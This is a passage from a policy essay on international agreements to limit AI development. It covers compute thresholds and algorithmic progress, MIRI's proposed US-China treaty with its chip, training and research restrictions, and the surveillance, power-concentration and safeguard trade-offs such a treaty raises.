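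Other estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's later best guess is tenfold a year when later training stages are included, with an 80 percent chance that the rate is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 20-fold a year for developers catching up to a capability others have already reached. The table applies each rate to a threshold that starts at 10²⁶.

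| Yearly fall in computing needed | Where the rate comes from | Threshold after three years | H100 chips for a 100-day run | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | Epoch AI's reading of Gundlach and colleagues | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | about 1,050 | 8.2 |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues' assumption | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | about 430 | 6.0 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 4.6 × 10²³ | 54 | 3.7 |
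| 10-fold | Anson Ho's later best guess | 1.0 × 10²³ | 12 | 2.9 |
| 20-fold | MIRI's expectation for catching up | 1.3 × 10²² | 2 | 2.2 |

Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold, roughly two years of progress at their assumed rate. An agreement that lowered its threshold on a fixed schedule could therefore cover harmless users too early or miss dangerous models after a breakthrough. It would be better to test what small models can do and lower the threshold if they prove dangerous.

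### A demanding proposal

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. They propose an agreement led by the United States and China that could last for decades. Its main restrictions cover chips, training and research:

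- Chips: governments would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared, monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, but would need approval to transfer them.
- Training: nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
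- Research: governments would monitor or ban work that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on more efficient AI chips. Where they banned research, they would also ban funding, teaching and publishing it. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

The research limits require governments to monitor people as well as machines. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or now worked in nearby fields, and could track their jobs. The number of people affected would depend greatly on what counts as a nearby field. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people.

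Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea", but consider this one necessary because of the falling threshold. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Governments might be unable to monitor those computers, and Scher and colleagues think doing so would be wrong anyway. They would therefore restrict a fairly small group of researchers to avoid monitoring everyone who owns a computer.

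The ban would have to be very effective. Sixteen H100s take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which makes secret training on an unmonitored cluster impractical, but a single sixfold improvement in algorithms would cut the time for the same capability to four months.

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the US lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information. They also concede that a government could use centralised chips, monitored training and the tracking of researchers for authoritarian ends. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous, and they regard even a 10 percent chance of human extinction as unacceptable.

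They also expect the risk of authoritarianism to be higher without an agreement. They argue that a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research.

Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is fairly near and would give its owners that much power. Someone who doubts either point will see major drawbacks and little benefit. Another of their precedents is also a warning, because until 1996 the United States used arms-export rules to hold back private development of encryption, which people now rely on for online banking.

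### Surveillance and the vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what governments would have to do if ordinary people could cause a catastrophe. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials, governments would have to stop almost everyone who wanted to. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts human officers.

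Monitoring data centres is far less intrusive, and can work as long as dangerous AI requires thousands of chips. Bostrom's scenario would become relevant if a home computer were enough. He doesn't claim that the world is vulnerable in this way, and he warns that building a system of "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it for that.

Critics give that risk more weight. The economist Bryan Caplan had already argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government could be especially durable, because no free countries would remain as rivals or examples. The philosopher Émile Torres, in *Against Longtermism* (2021), objects to the reasoning behind such proposals, because almost any intrusion can seem justified if preventing extinction protects an astronomical number of future people.

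Suppose surveillance would reduce the chance of extinction from 10 to 4 percent but could also lead to a lasting tyranny. If tyranny is as bad as extinction, surveillance is worthwhile only if it adds less than 6 percentage points to the chance of tyranny. If the chance that a government turns the system into a tyranny is 0.2 percent each year, the total chance is about 1 percent over five years and almost 6 percent over thirty. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but the danger of abuse grows with the length of an agreement.

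### Large companies and the state

Monitoring could also protect those who already have power. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power, because governments and a few companies would have full use of the best models while everyone else would get only the access they allowed. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in 2023 that some large companies encouraged fears of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI.

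A company's motives don't show whether a rule would reduce danger, but the rule does affect competition. A $1 million inspection would add 0.3 percent to the cost of a project with $365 million worth of chips, but almost 60 percent to one with $1.7 million worth. Lowering the threshold for inspections extends them to the developers least able to afford them.

MIRI's agreement would give established companies a further advantage. They could keep selling existing models that took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, but a newcomer could not train a rival on that scale. Newcomers could download some of the existing models for free, but could not use more than 10²³ operations to improve one.

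Governments could also use monitoring to favour some companies over others. The AI Futures Project considers this a bigger danger when regulators rely on expert judgments of how risky a company is, because outsiders can't easily prove that an assessor was biased. A numerical limit on computing applies to every large company equally, so it would be harder to use against a company that officials disliked. This is an argument for simple rules even where expert judgment would measure risk better.

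### What safeguards can protect

| Safeguard | Objection it helps to meet | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Size thresholds | Small developers can't afford to enter | A computing threshold has to keep falling |
| Monitoring data centres instead of people | Governments would watch ordinary computer users | Customers' data passes through data centres, and research bans still need checks on people |
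| Legal limits on the use of data | Inspectors could misuse private information | Someone has to enforce the limits |
| Expiry dates | Emergency powers become permanent | Governments may keep renewing them |
| Independent courts | Officials could treat a company or researcher unfairly | Not every country has them |
| Monitoring the monitors | Inspectors could abuse their powers or favour a company | The overseers also need independence |

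A size threshold can use revenue as well as computing. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, applies its strictest duties to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. A revenue test would keep protecting small businesses even if the computing threshold fell, but it could exempt a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing.

Limits on the use of data must bind everyone who receives it. MIRI's agreement would log access to training data and forbid inspectors from removing storage devices. But the international body would have to pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments. The agreement could protect privacy better if the body passed on only its verdicts and the evidence for suspected breaches. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI auditors, whose memories people could erase after each inspection.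 That would protect employees and customers only if nobody could make the auditors report more than the rules allowed.

MIRI's proposed agreement has no expiry date. A conference would review it every three years, but either the United States or China could block changes. An expiry date would end the restrictions unless governments renewed them. But renewal can become routine. The US Congress renewed Section 702, a surveillance power with an expiry date, in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

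An expiry date can also weaken compliance. If developers playing the repeated game in Table A know which round is the last, both will cut safety in that round because neither can be punished later. They then have nothing to lose by cutting safety in the round before, and so on back to the start. This doesn't happen if an outside enforcer can still penalise breaches in the last round, or in Table B if the developers trust each other.

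Courts and outside oversight are most useful when the monitored parties can't control them. Under MIRI's agreement, a council with only the United States and China as its first members would settle disputes. Both would have to approve any special inspection of a suspected site, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. An independent body could at least publish how many inspections each government had refused and what data the inspectors had collected. METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted its findings is a small example of the same protection.

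None of these safeguards would let a researcher publish a banned method while the ban lasted. Governments could avoid such bans by monitoring chips so thoroughly that nobody could secretly use a published method to train a dangerous model. backslashN notes that Plan A, an earlier AI Futures Project proposal, called for making algorithmic progress public on this reasoning. If small clusters escape the monitoring, governments will find it harder to allow both open research and private computing.
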